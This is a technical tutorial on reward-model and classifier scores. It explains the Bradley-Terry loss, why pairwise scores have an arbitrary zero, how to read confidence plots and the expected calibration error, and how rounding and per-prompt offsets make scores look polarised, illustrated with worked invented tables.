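# Polarised reward-model scores: how to recognise them, read confidence plots, recalibrate and set thresholds

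## What a reward model's score means

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text instead of writing it. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots that Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Related scorers are used as filters, such as classifiers that sort responses into safe and unsafe.

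Reward models' scores often fall into two groups, one at large positive values and one at large negative values, with little in between. This pattern has no settled name, and "polarisation" is just a description of it. It is easiest to see after converting the scores to probabilities. Nearly all of them are then close to 0 or 1, so the usual plot of confidence against accuracy has most of its data at the two ends and almost none in the middle. Whether this is a problem depends on what the scores represent, which varies with how developers trained the model.

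### From language model to scorer

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each position. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, turns a hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a linear layer that has a single output. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes doing this to LLaMA-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, using a new layer that starts from random weights and outputs one number for each response. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, calls the new layer a "one-row score head"; the unembedding matrix it replaces has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Developers usually read the score at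 the last token, because the model has processed the whole response only at that point.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used this design, which has changed little since. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) start from a 70-billion-parameter chat model and add a layer that converts the hidden state at the end of the response to a score.

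A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a person preferred. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The label does not record how good either response is or how large the difference is, so two excellent responses can produce the same label as two useless ones.

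### The Bradley-Terry loss

Learning scores from such labels requires a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all pairwise reward models take theirs from the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has some positive strength, and that a judge picks A over B with probability

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Write each strength as e^s, where the score s can be any number, and divide top and bottom by the strength of A. The result is

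P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(s_A − s_B)) = σ(Δ).

Here Δ is the margin, the difference between the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^-z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the margin is the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1−p)).

Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of each probability and reversing its sign turns this into a penalty for each pair, which the training procedure averages and minimises:

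loss = −log σ(Δ), with Δ = score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one.

As Lambert shows, some codebases write the same quantity as log(1 + e^-Δ). A few values are worth having at hand:

| Size of margin | σ | Odds | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
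| 5 | 0.9933 | 148 to 1 | 0.0067 | 5.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.000045 | 10.000 |

For negative numbers, σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so σ(−2) is 0.119. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, which is called saturation. Going from 0 to 5 raises the probability by 0.49, but going from 5 to 10 raises it by less than 0.007, although both steps multiply the odds by about 148. The loss for a correctly ordered pair shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training continues to favour larger margins.

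### The arbitrary zero

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt the scores −12 and −14. The margin is 2, and the model's probability that people prefer the first is 0.88. Now add 20 to both. The scores become 8 and 6, and the margin, the probability and the loss are what they were. In general, any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt x cancels:

σ((s_A + C(x)) − (s_B + C(x))) = σ(s_A − s_B).

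*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training on preferences without a separate reward model, states this as a definition and a lemma. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities. (The implicit reward that the method produces is one member of such a family.)

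A score of −12 therefore can't be interpreted on its own. It may belong to the better of two excellent responses or to the worse of two bad ones. Applying the sigmoid to it gives 0.000006, which looks like near-certainty but is only the probability of beating an imaginary response with a score of 0. The loss doesn't tie a score of 0 to any real response, and 0 isn't a boundary between good and bad responses.

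The offset C(x) can change from prompt to prompt, so the loss does not make scores comparable across prompts either. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward models used in groups, calls the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. If each model in a group has its own offsets, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless.

Developers can set the zero point of a reward model's scores in several ways, but none makes zero represent a fixed level of quality. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model by a constant so that responses written by its labellers had a mean score of 0. This sets the average but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. Zero then lies near the middle of the pair, whether the responses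 were good or poor. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) subtracts an offset from each judge's scores and divides by a scale, using data kept apart from training and evaluation, but its equations still include a further offset for each prompt.

In practice, one network scores all prompts with the same weights, so its per-prompt offsets are unlikely to be random, and raw scores may well track quality across prompts to some degree. The pairwise loss does not guarantee this, so anyone who relies on it has to test it first.

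Doubling all scores doubles every margin, which changes the probabilities and the loss. Preference data therefore constrain the difference between two scores but not their absolute values.

### Classifiers and judges

A classifier learns from absolute labels. Each training example is one response with a label of its own, such as unsafe (y = 1) or safe (y = 0), and there is no second response to compare. The architecture can be identical to a reward model's, with a single output z, but the loss is binary cross-entropy:

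loss = −[y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))].

When a reward model is trained as a classifier, the sigmoid acts on the score itself, so a score of 0 means a probability of 50%. Adding a constant to every score changes the probabilities and the loss, unlike in a pairwise model. A shift of 3, for example, would turn every 0.50 into 0.95. Lambert's example of such a classifier is the outcome reward model, which learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect and needs no pairs. The name alone doesn't show how a model was trained, however, because some developers pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and train on the difference between their scores. The result is a pairwise reward model, and its zero is arbitrary.

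The third kind of scorer is an ordinary language model used as a judge. It keeps its unembedding layer, and the user puts the question in the prompt, for instance whether a response is safe, with "yes" or "no" as the permitted answers. The probability comes from the numbers that the unembedding layer gives to those two tokens. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary,

P(yes) = e^(ℓ_yes) / (e^(ℓ_yes) + e^(ℓ_no)) = σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no),

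where ℓ is the number for each token. The difference between the two serves as the judge's score, and zero is the point at which both words are equally likely. That resembles a classifier's zero, but its origin is weaker. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, points out that training optimises next-token probabilities for language modelling and not for the calibration of decisions. Some judges also write a critique before their verdict, as the generative reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* do. The probability at the verdict token then depends on the critique that the model has just written.

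| Scorer | Training data | Meaning of a score of 0 | Source of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reward model | Preference pairs | None | σ of the margin between two responses |
| Classifier | Single responses with absolute labels | Model's 50% point | σ of the score |
| Language model as judge | General text, often with further tuning | "Yes" and "no" equally likely | σ of the difference between the two tokens |

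### Confidence, calibration and the confidence plot

Confidence is the probability that a scorer assigns to the answer it picks. For a classifier this is the larger of p and 1 − p, and for a pair it is σ(|Δ|), so it is never below 0.5. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the answers are correct. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and neither outcome matches a confidence of 0.7 (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). Ten predictions at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven are correct.

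A confidence plot, usually called a reliability diagram in the literature, shows whether the scores are calibrated. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Lane advises against using the bin's centre instead of the mean, because the predictions may bunch at one side. If calibration is perfect, all points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.

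The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a calibrated model with that accuracy would have an average confidence of about 0.72. The margin is the log-odds of the confidence, so a confidence of 0.72 corresponds to a margin of just under 1, which is a rough guide to the size of margins in a healthy case. The following table shows invented data for 1,000 pairs from such a model.

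| Confidence bin | Pairs | Mean confidence | Margin at that confidence | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 114 | 0.57 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 250 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 160 | 0.64 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 250 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 190 | 0.76 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 166 | 0.83 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 94 | 0.94 |

All five points lie within 0.02 of the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.014. Even in the top row, a typical margin is only about 3.

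If an analyst plotting preference pairs always subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's and treats the difference as a prediction, every outcome is "true" and there is nothing to calibrate against. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. Probabilities then run from 0 to 1, and the left half of the plot mirrors the right.

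Margins can measure confidence well. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on users' conversations with chatbots and converted the margin to a probability with a fitted sigmoid. It reported an average gap of less than 3% between confidence and accuracy.

### Calibration and ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. It depends only on the sign of each margin. Doubling every score in the example above leaves the same 724 pairs correctly ranked, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no difference. But the confidence in the middle row rises from 0.75 to 0.90 while accuracy there remains 0.76, and the ECE rises from 0.014 to about 0.11 (taking every pair at its row's mean).

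Good calibration does not prove that a score is useful either. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a predictor which returns the dataset average for every input has an ECE of zero. Roitman gives an example of 1,000 emails, 600 of them spam. A filter that gives every email a 0.6 probability of being spam is calibrated but cannot tell one email from another. A second filter gives 0.95 to one half and 0.05 to the other, when the actual shares of spam are 80% and 40%. Its ECE is 0.25, but it does separate the emails more likely to be spam from those less likely to be.

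In measured results, higher accuracy has come with both better and worse calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grouped ratings into bad, normal and good before computing the ECE. On the RewardBench test set, one 32-billion-parameter model had 81.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.6%, while a further-tuned version had 90.9% accuracy and an ECE of 5.2%. In image recognition, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older five-layer one on a 100-class test, but had a higher ECE (16.5% against 4.9%).

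## Recognising polarised scores

Polarisation is visible in histograms of the scores but not in ranking accuracy. A histogram of the scores after the sigmoid shows how many lie near 0 or 1, and a histogram of the raw scores helps to explain why.

### The two histograms

For a classifier or a judge, the analyst plots the score z of every case beside σ(z). For a pairwise reward model, the analyst plots the margin Δ beside σ(Δ) instead, because the sigmoid of a single score has no meaning there. In an extreme example from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. The mean score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. A sigmoid would turn practically all of the first model's scores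 into 0 and the second's into 1. Even two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had means of −30.4 and −9.3.

A histogram of margins can have two peaks even when the responses don't fall into two groups. If the analyst counts each pair in both orders, the histogram is symmetric, and it has two peaks whenever the responses in a typical pair clearly differ in score. For example, margins clustered around 4 reappear around −4, with a valley between. To find out whether the responses fall into two groups, the analyst needs the raw scores of many responses to the same prompt.

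Three figures are worth recording with the histograms:

- The share of cases with a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99, which means a score (or margin) beyond ±4.6.
- The spread of the raw scores, as a standard deviation and a few percentiles. The standard deviation alone is ambiguous, because scores split evenly between −6 and 6 have the same value, 6, as a single wide hump.
- The number of probabilities that are exactly 0 or exactly 1.

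Five conditions can produce very similar histograms of probabilities, and several may be present at once. The table lists them in a convenient order for testing. Only the last two tests need labels.

| Condition | Raw scores | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in storage | Many different scores share a probability of exactly 1 | Apply the sigmoid again at higher precision |
| One broad hump | A single wide peak, highest in the middle | Count the peaks in the raw scores |
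| Prompts with different offsets | Two peaks in the pooled data, one within each prompt | Subtract each prompt's mean score |
| Easy cases | Two groups, with few errors in either | Accuracy matches confidence |
| Overconfidence | Any shape with a large spread | Accuracy falls short of confidence |

### Rounding in storage

Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction (*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so the largest one below 1 is 0.9961, and anything above the halfway point, 0.9980, rounds to 1. The sigmoid reaches 0.9980 at a score of ln 511, or about 6.2, so scores of 7 and 70 both become a probability of 1. With 32-bit numbers, the probability rounds to 1 for scores above 25 × ln 2, or about 17.3.

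Rounding affects probabilities near 0 much less than those near 1, because floating-point numbers are closer together near 0. The smallest normal bfloat16 number is 2^-126, which the sigmoid reaches only at a score of about −87. If the raw scores are roughly symmetric, a file with thousands of exact 1s and no exact 0s is therefore a strong sign of rounding.

The test is to convert the raw scores to 32-bit or 64-bit numbers before applying the sigmoid, then count the exact 1s again. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) recommends this order for search systems, where rounding creates false ties between documents. Scores of 20 and 25 still both become exactly 1 in 32 bits, which contradicts the paper's claim that different 16-bit scores always remain different after a 32-bit sigmoid. The proof relies on the sigmoid's greatest slope, 1/4, but ties arise where the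 slope is close to zero. The remedy works for moderate scores, but for large ones it is safer to rank by the raw score and store it, since it can't be recovered from a probability of 1.

Rounding affects raw scores too. *FoAViS* (2026), a study of a computer-vision system whose largest outputs became tied after rounding, states that bfloat16 numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−7) apart. The spacing is 1/32 for scores between 4 and 8, and 1/8 for scores between 16 and 32. The scores that Christian and colleagues print fit this spacing. One model's top tokens score 4.344, 4.312 and 4.281, and several of its lowest tokens tie at −9.5. In a histogram with bins narrower than the spacing, such scores appear as separate spikes, which are easy to mistake for real structure.

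### One broad hump

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 6, so they have a single peak at 0. After the sigmoid, about 71% of them are below 0.1 or above 0.9. A histogram with ten equal bins has 36% of the scores in each end bin and less than 3% in each of the two middle bins, so the scores appear to form two groups.

The cause is saturation: all the scores above 2.2, however widely they range, go into the last of the ten bins.

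It does not take a standard deviation of 6. The density of the probabilities is the density of the scores divided by the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p). For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives

z / s² = tanh(z / 2).

If s² is 2 or less, the only solution is z = 0, and the probabilities have a single peak in the middle. If s² is greater than 2, there are two more solutions, one on each side, and the middle becomes a dip. A single peak in the margins therefore becomes two peaks in the probabilities when the standard deviation is above √2, or about 1.41. The 1,000 invented pairs in the previous section, counted in both orders, have margins with a standard deviation of about 1.35, just under this limit.

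| Standard deviation of scores | Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Below 0.01 or above 0.99 | Exactly 1 in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | under 0.001% | 0% |
| 2 | 27% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| 6 | 71% | 44% | 15% |
| 10 | 83% | 65% | 27% |

In a histogram of the raw scores, the bins around 0 are the tallest if the scores form a single hump centred there, and among the lowest if they form two separate groups. A good fit with two normal curves does not prove that the groups are separate, because two curves of equal size and width add up to a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

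A scorer with a hump may or may not be overconfident. With a standard deviation of 6, the mean confidence is about 0.91. That is right for a scorer that is correct 91% of the time, but far too high for one with the 72% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models.

### Prompts with different offsets

A pairwise reward model's scores can have a different zero for each prompt, so a pooled histogram may mostly show differences between prompts. Suppose a test set is half mathematics and half creative writing. The mathematics responses score −8 on average and the writing responses 6, with a standard deviation of 1 among responses to any one prompt. The pooled scores form two narrow peaks 14 points apart. The model's predictions are not polarised, though, because two responses to the same prompt typically differ by only about 1.1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.75.

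You can check for this by subtracting each prompt's mean score from its scores and redrawing the histogram. In the example, the two peaks merge into one. Centring the scores this way does not change the model's preferences within a prompt. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selecting responses across prompts, checked eighteen such centrings of 378 prompts and found that none changed the order within any prompt. It also helps to split the variance of the scores into the variance of the prompt means and the average variance within prompts. In the example these are 49 and 1, so 98% of the variance lies between prompts.

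The check needs many responses per prompt. With only two, subtracting their mean leaves +Δ/2 and −Δ/2, so the centred scores are always symmetric and may again show two peaks.

Score distributions can differ between prompts in shape as well as in mean. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a Bradley-Terry reward model to score 100 responses to each of 10 random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts the points departed clearly from a straight line, by an amount that varied with the prompt. They describe the model as miscalibrated, but they define a response's calibrated reward as the share of reference responses that it beats. The points would form a straight line only if the scores were evenly spread, so even an ordinary single-peaked distribution would depart from one. The result is therefore evidence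 that the shape of the distribution depends on the prompt, not that the model is overconfident. Subtracting each prompt's mean may therefore not be enough, and standard deviations should be compared prompt by prompt. This comparison needs the original scores, because ranks are evenly spread whatever the shape of the score distribution.

Classifiers need a different version of the test because their zero score corresponds to a probability of 50%, and subtracting the mean would lose that information. If the test data combine collections of jailbreak attempts and ordinary conversations, two peaks may be correct, or the classifier may only be recognising which collection a text came from. Plotting the scores for each collection separately and measuring accuracy within it will distinguish these cases. A classifier that gives the same high scores to safe and unsafe responses in the jailbreak collection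 has learned to recognise the collection.

### Easy cases and overconfidence

The raw scores for a single prompt sometimes still have two peaks. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), a paper on generating better responses without retraining the model, includes histograms of the scores that an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tülu 3 family gave to 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. The scores for each problem formed two peaks with different means and widths, and the same pattern appeared with all three reward models in the study. The paper suggests that the cause may be the Bradley-Terry loss, which rewards a model for widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. A simpler possible explanation is that the responses themselves fell into two groups, because a solution to one of these problems is either right or wrong. Colouring the histogram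 by correctness would show whether the peaks match those groups.

That is the general method for telling easy cases from overconfidence. Both produce similar scores, but an overconfident scorer is wrong more often.

A rough version needs only two numbers. Let s be the share of cases with a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. Each of those has a confidence of at least 0.99, and every other case has at least 0.5, so

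mean confidence ≥ 0.99s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.49s.

An accuracy below this bound therefore indicates overconfidence. A reward model with 72.4% accuracy can have at most 46% of its pairs in the extreme range without being overconfident. If 80% are in that range, its mean confidence is at least 0.89, which exceeds its accuracy by at least 17 percentage points.

A scorer above the bound may still be overconfident, so the next step is to count errors at the ends. Among 500 cases with a confidence above 0.99, a calibrated scorer should make about five errors or fewer, so forty would be far too many. Some of those forty may be labelling mistakes, so it is worth rereading them before concluding that the scorer is overconfident. But if the labels reflect real disagreement between people, the confidence is too high, because the model is supposed to predict how often people choose each response.

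Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, describe a classifier that appears to have two peaks for good reason. A language model rates each text on 19 features, such as emotional language and internal contradictions, and a logistic regression turns the ratings into a probability that the text is misinformation. On texts held back from training, most probabilities for true texts were near 0 and most for false texts near 1. The confidence plots nevertheless stayed reasonably close to the diagonal. The tool also sorts texts into six bands, with these results:

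| Predicted probability of misinformation | Texts | Share actually false |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 35 | 0.09 |
| 0.15–0.34 | 28 | 0.32 |
| 0.35–0.49 | 11 | 0.36 |
| 0.50–0.64 | 18 | 0.56 |
| 0.65–0.79 | 13 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 and above | 48 | 0.88 |

More than half of the 153 texts are in the two outer bands, where the observed shares roughly match the probabilities. However, the evidence is thin. With 48 texts in the top band, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.94, which would fit a mean prediction of 0.88 but not one of 0.97. Spitale and Germani also used the same texts to derive the bands from calibration curves and to check them. They show histograms only of the probabilities, so the raw scores might still form one broad hump. *FakeSpotter* is best read as showing that two peaks and tolerable calibration can occur together.

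### Published score distributions

Few papers publish histograms of raw scores, and the published ones vary in shape. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, all ten reward models gave most tokens low scores and a few much higher ones, so each distribution had a long right tail. The standard deviations ranged from less than 0.04 to about 3.5. Most of these single-token replies were word fragments, bits of code or otherwise useless, so the distributions for ordinary responses could look quite different.

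*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) chose four prompts without looking at the scores and used 8,192 realistic responses to each. It compared the sorted scores for each prompt with those expected from a normal distribution and found that the two need not agree. Skew or heavy tails can cause such a mismatch as easily as a second peak can, so the result is a reason not to assume a normal curve, but it does not establish polarisation.

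Video reward models often have the opposite problem. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six of them with human ratings after converting all scores to a 1 to 5 scale. Two models scored most videos near the bottom of the scale, two scored many near the top, and a fifth produced several narrow peaks. The sixth had a fairly broad and continuous distribution, but it also differed from the human ratings.

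In a separate test, Tang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that accepts video, to write a score for each of 240 videos. Its mean score was 4.75, against about 3.65 for the human raters, and its standard deviation was only 0.20. It gave the two videos different scores in just 58 of 240 pairs. Asking for a written number caused part of the problem. When they instead averaged the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, the scores differed in 239 of the 240 pairs and ranked about 80% of them correctly. The scores were still close together, with a standard deviation of 0.26, but they preserved an ordering that the written scores had mostly lost.

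## Reading and redrawing the confidence plot

The usual confidence plot divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) traces this layout to a table of rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920, and notes that many papers still use ten bins or fewer. The layout suited Hallenbeck's 123 forecasts, of which only two were 80% or higher and none was below 10% (the table is reproduced in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). Polarised scores instead fall almost entirely in the two outer bins.

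### An example in ten bins

Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 responses a probability of being unsafe, and people then check every response. The data here are invented.

| Predicted probability | Responses | Mean prediction | Unsafe | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 460 | 0.005 | 23 | 0.05 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 8 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.57 |
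| 0.4–0.5 | 8 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 8 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 7 | 0.65 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 7 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 8 | 0.85 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.9–1 | 480 | 0.995 | 456 | 0.95 |

The eight middle points on the plot zigzag around the diagonal, but each is based on only seven or eight responses. For a true share near 0.5, the 95% interval is about ±1.96 × √(0.25/7.5), or ±0.36, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could easily produce the same zigzag. Across the eight bins, the predictions add up to 30 unsafe responses, and the actual count is 31.

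The real problem is in the top bin, although on a plot 10 cm high its point lies only 4.5 mm below the diagonal, while two of the middle points are 22 mm away from it. A mean prediction of 0.995 implies 2.4 safe responses among the bin's 480, but there are 24. The 95% interval for the share of safe responses is about 3.4% to 7.3%, well above the predicted 0.5%. The classifier is also overconfident in the bottom bin, where it predicted 2.3 unsafe responses and there are 23.

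Both ends are overconfident, although one point is above the diagonal and the other below it. They fall on opposite sides because the horizontal axis here is the probability of one class (unsafe), not the confidence in whichever answer the classifier picks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises readers to check the axis labels of any binary plot, since both versions are in use. It also notes that early diagrams included a histogram of the predictions, which most later papers have dropped. Without one, readers can't tell that one point stands for 480 responses and its neighbour for eight. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that sparsely populated bins can make the diagram misleading. If there is no room for a histogram, you can make the area of each marker proportional to the number of cases.

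### Why the ECE looks small

Multiplying each bin's gap by its number of responses gives 20.7 for the bottom bin, 21.6 for the top one and 8.4 for the other eight together. The ECE is therefore

(20.7 + 21.6 + 8.4) / 1,000 = 0.051.

That would pass for a good result. It is close to the 5.2% of the best model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* and far below the 26.7% of the baseline there, Qwen-2.5-32B. (Those figures come from a different task, so the comparison is only a guide to what readers are used to.)

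The ECE looks small because it measures absolute differences in probability. Predicting 0.995 when the truth is 0.95 and predicting 0.545 when the truth is 0.50 both count as 0.045, although errors are ten times as common as predicted in the first case and only about a tenth more common in the second. An overconfident scorer's ECE also can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. A scorer with 95% accuracy that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9999999 has an ECE of 0.05.

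In the example, the middle bins add 0.008 to the ECE. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same predictions would add about as much by chance, so this part of the ECE is uninformative.

Giving every bin the same weight makes matters worse. Lane describes one such metric, the average calibration error, which researchers proposed for object detection because so many detections have a confidence near zero. In the example it is 0.122, and 93% of that comes from the 60 responses in the middle. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) call binned calibration errors "unreliable and largely unusable" because the values change so much with the number of bins. However, they weight each bin by its width, which for ten bins of equal width again gives 0.122. Their criticism therefore applies to a version that gives sparse bins far more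 influence than the usual definition does.

### How much data extreme confidence needs

Twenty-four errors are enough to refute a prediction of 0.995. Confirming one takes much more data. Suppose the true error rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and p ≈ 3/n for small p.

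Even if the top bin had contained no errors, the bound would have been 3/480, or 0.6%, which is too high to confirm an error rate of 0.5%.

| Confidence to confirm | Score or margin | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 300 |
| 0.995 | 5.3 | 600 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 3,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 30,000 |

A margin of 10 implies one error in about 22,000 cases, and checking that would take about 66,000 cases. All of them must have the confidence in question, so the whole test set has to be larger. The 30,000 cases needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 are a minimum, because they are enough only if the scorer makes no errors. A scorer whose error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 will make three errors in 30,000 cases on average, and has only a 5% chance of making none. With one error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases,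 and the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases.

Current benchmarks for reward models are smaller than this. *SESSE* (2026) reports 2,985 pairs for the original RewardBench, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports about 16,000 for PPE Preference, a set of human choices from the Chatbot Arena website. The other sizes in the table are from *EnGRICH* (2026).

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Upper bound on the error rate after a perfect result |
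|---|---|---|
| HREF (public part) | 1,452 | 0.21% |
| LitBench | 2,480 | 0.12% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 0.10% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,289 | 0.06% |
| PPE Preference | about 16,000 | 0.02% |

The bound for RewardBench 2 is too generous, because its 5,289 comparisons come from only 1,763 examples and so are not independent. All five sets together have about 28,000 comparisons, still short of 30,000, and pooling them would be hard to justify anyway. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, so a pooled error rate would mainly reflect the share of comparisons from each set. Different sets may also contain related cases, since most benchmarks before RewardBench 2 take their prompts from widely used evaluations, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025).

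Reward models are very unlikely to predict human preferences perfectly. The ten that *WildReward* compares agreed with the human choices in PPE 59% to 65% of the time. A confidence of 0.9999 would mean that one judgement in 10,000 goes the other way, and people disagree far more often than that. In MultiPref, where several annotators judge the same pair, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that annotators took opposite sides in 46% of examples. They agreed much more often on harmlessness, where they were unanimous in 87% of examples. Very high confidence is easier to justify for questions of that type, or for mathematics problems with a known answer.

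Small test sets are still useful, because it takes few cases to show that extreme confidence is unjustified. If a scorer gives 480 cases a confidence of 0.9999 but is right only 99% of the time, it will make about five errors, while the expected number at that confidence is about 0.05.

### Equal-count bins

A common way to avoid empty bins is to set the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of cases. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) did this for naive Bayes classifiers, after finding that many equal-width bins in the centre held very few cases.

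Redrawing the example this way requires more detail about the two ends, so the next table splits each end into three groups and merges the 60 middle responses. The log-odds columns are for later use.

| Predicted probability | Responses | Mean prediction | Unsafe | Observed share | Predicted log-odds | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 280 | 0.0003 | 12 | 0.043 | −8.1 | −3.1 |
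| 0.001–0.01 | 140 | 0.0045 | 7 | 0.05 | −5.4 | −2.9 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 40 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.10 | −3.2 | −2.2 |
| 0.1–0.9 | 60 | 0.50 | 31 | 0.52 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.9–0.99 | 40 | 0.96 | 36 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.99–0.999 | 160 | 0.9955 | 152 | 0.95 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Above 0.999 | 280 | 0.9997 | 268 | 0.957 | 8.1 | 3.1 |

With ten bins of 100 responses, the zigzag disappears, but the intervals at the ends widen from about ±0.02 to about ±0.04 because each bin there holds fewer responses. Eight of the ten points have mean predictions below 0.01 or above 0.99, so they overlap at the edges of the plot. The other two are at about 0.16 and 0.94. The bin at 0.16 covers predictions from below 0.01 to above 0.6, so overestimates and underestimates within it could cancel out and not show on the plot.

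Changing the bins can also change whether a model looks well calibrated. Xenopoulos and colleagues plotted a model that looked well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. For polarised scores, such a difference may be noise in the sparse bins, and the bin counts and intervals will show whether it is.

### The isotonic fit

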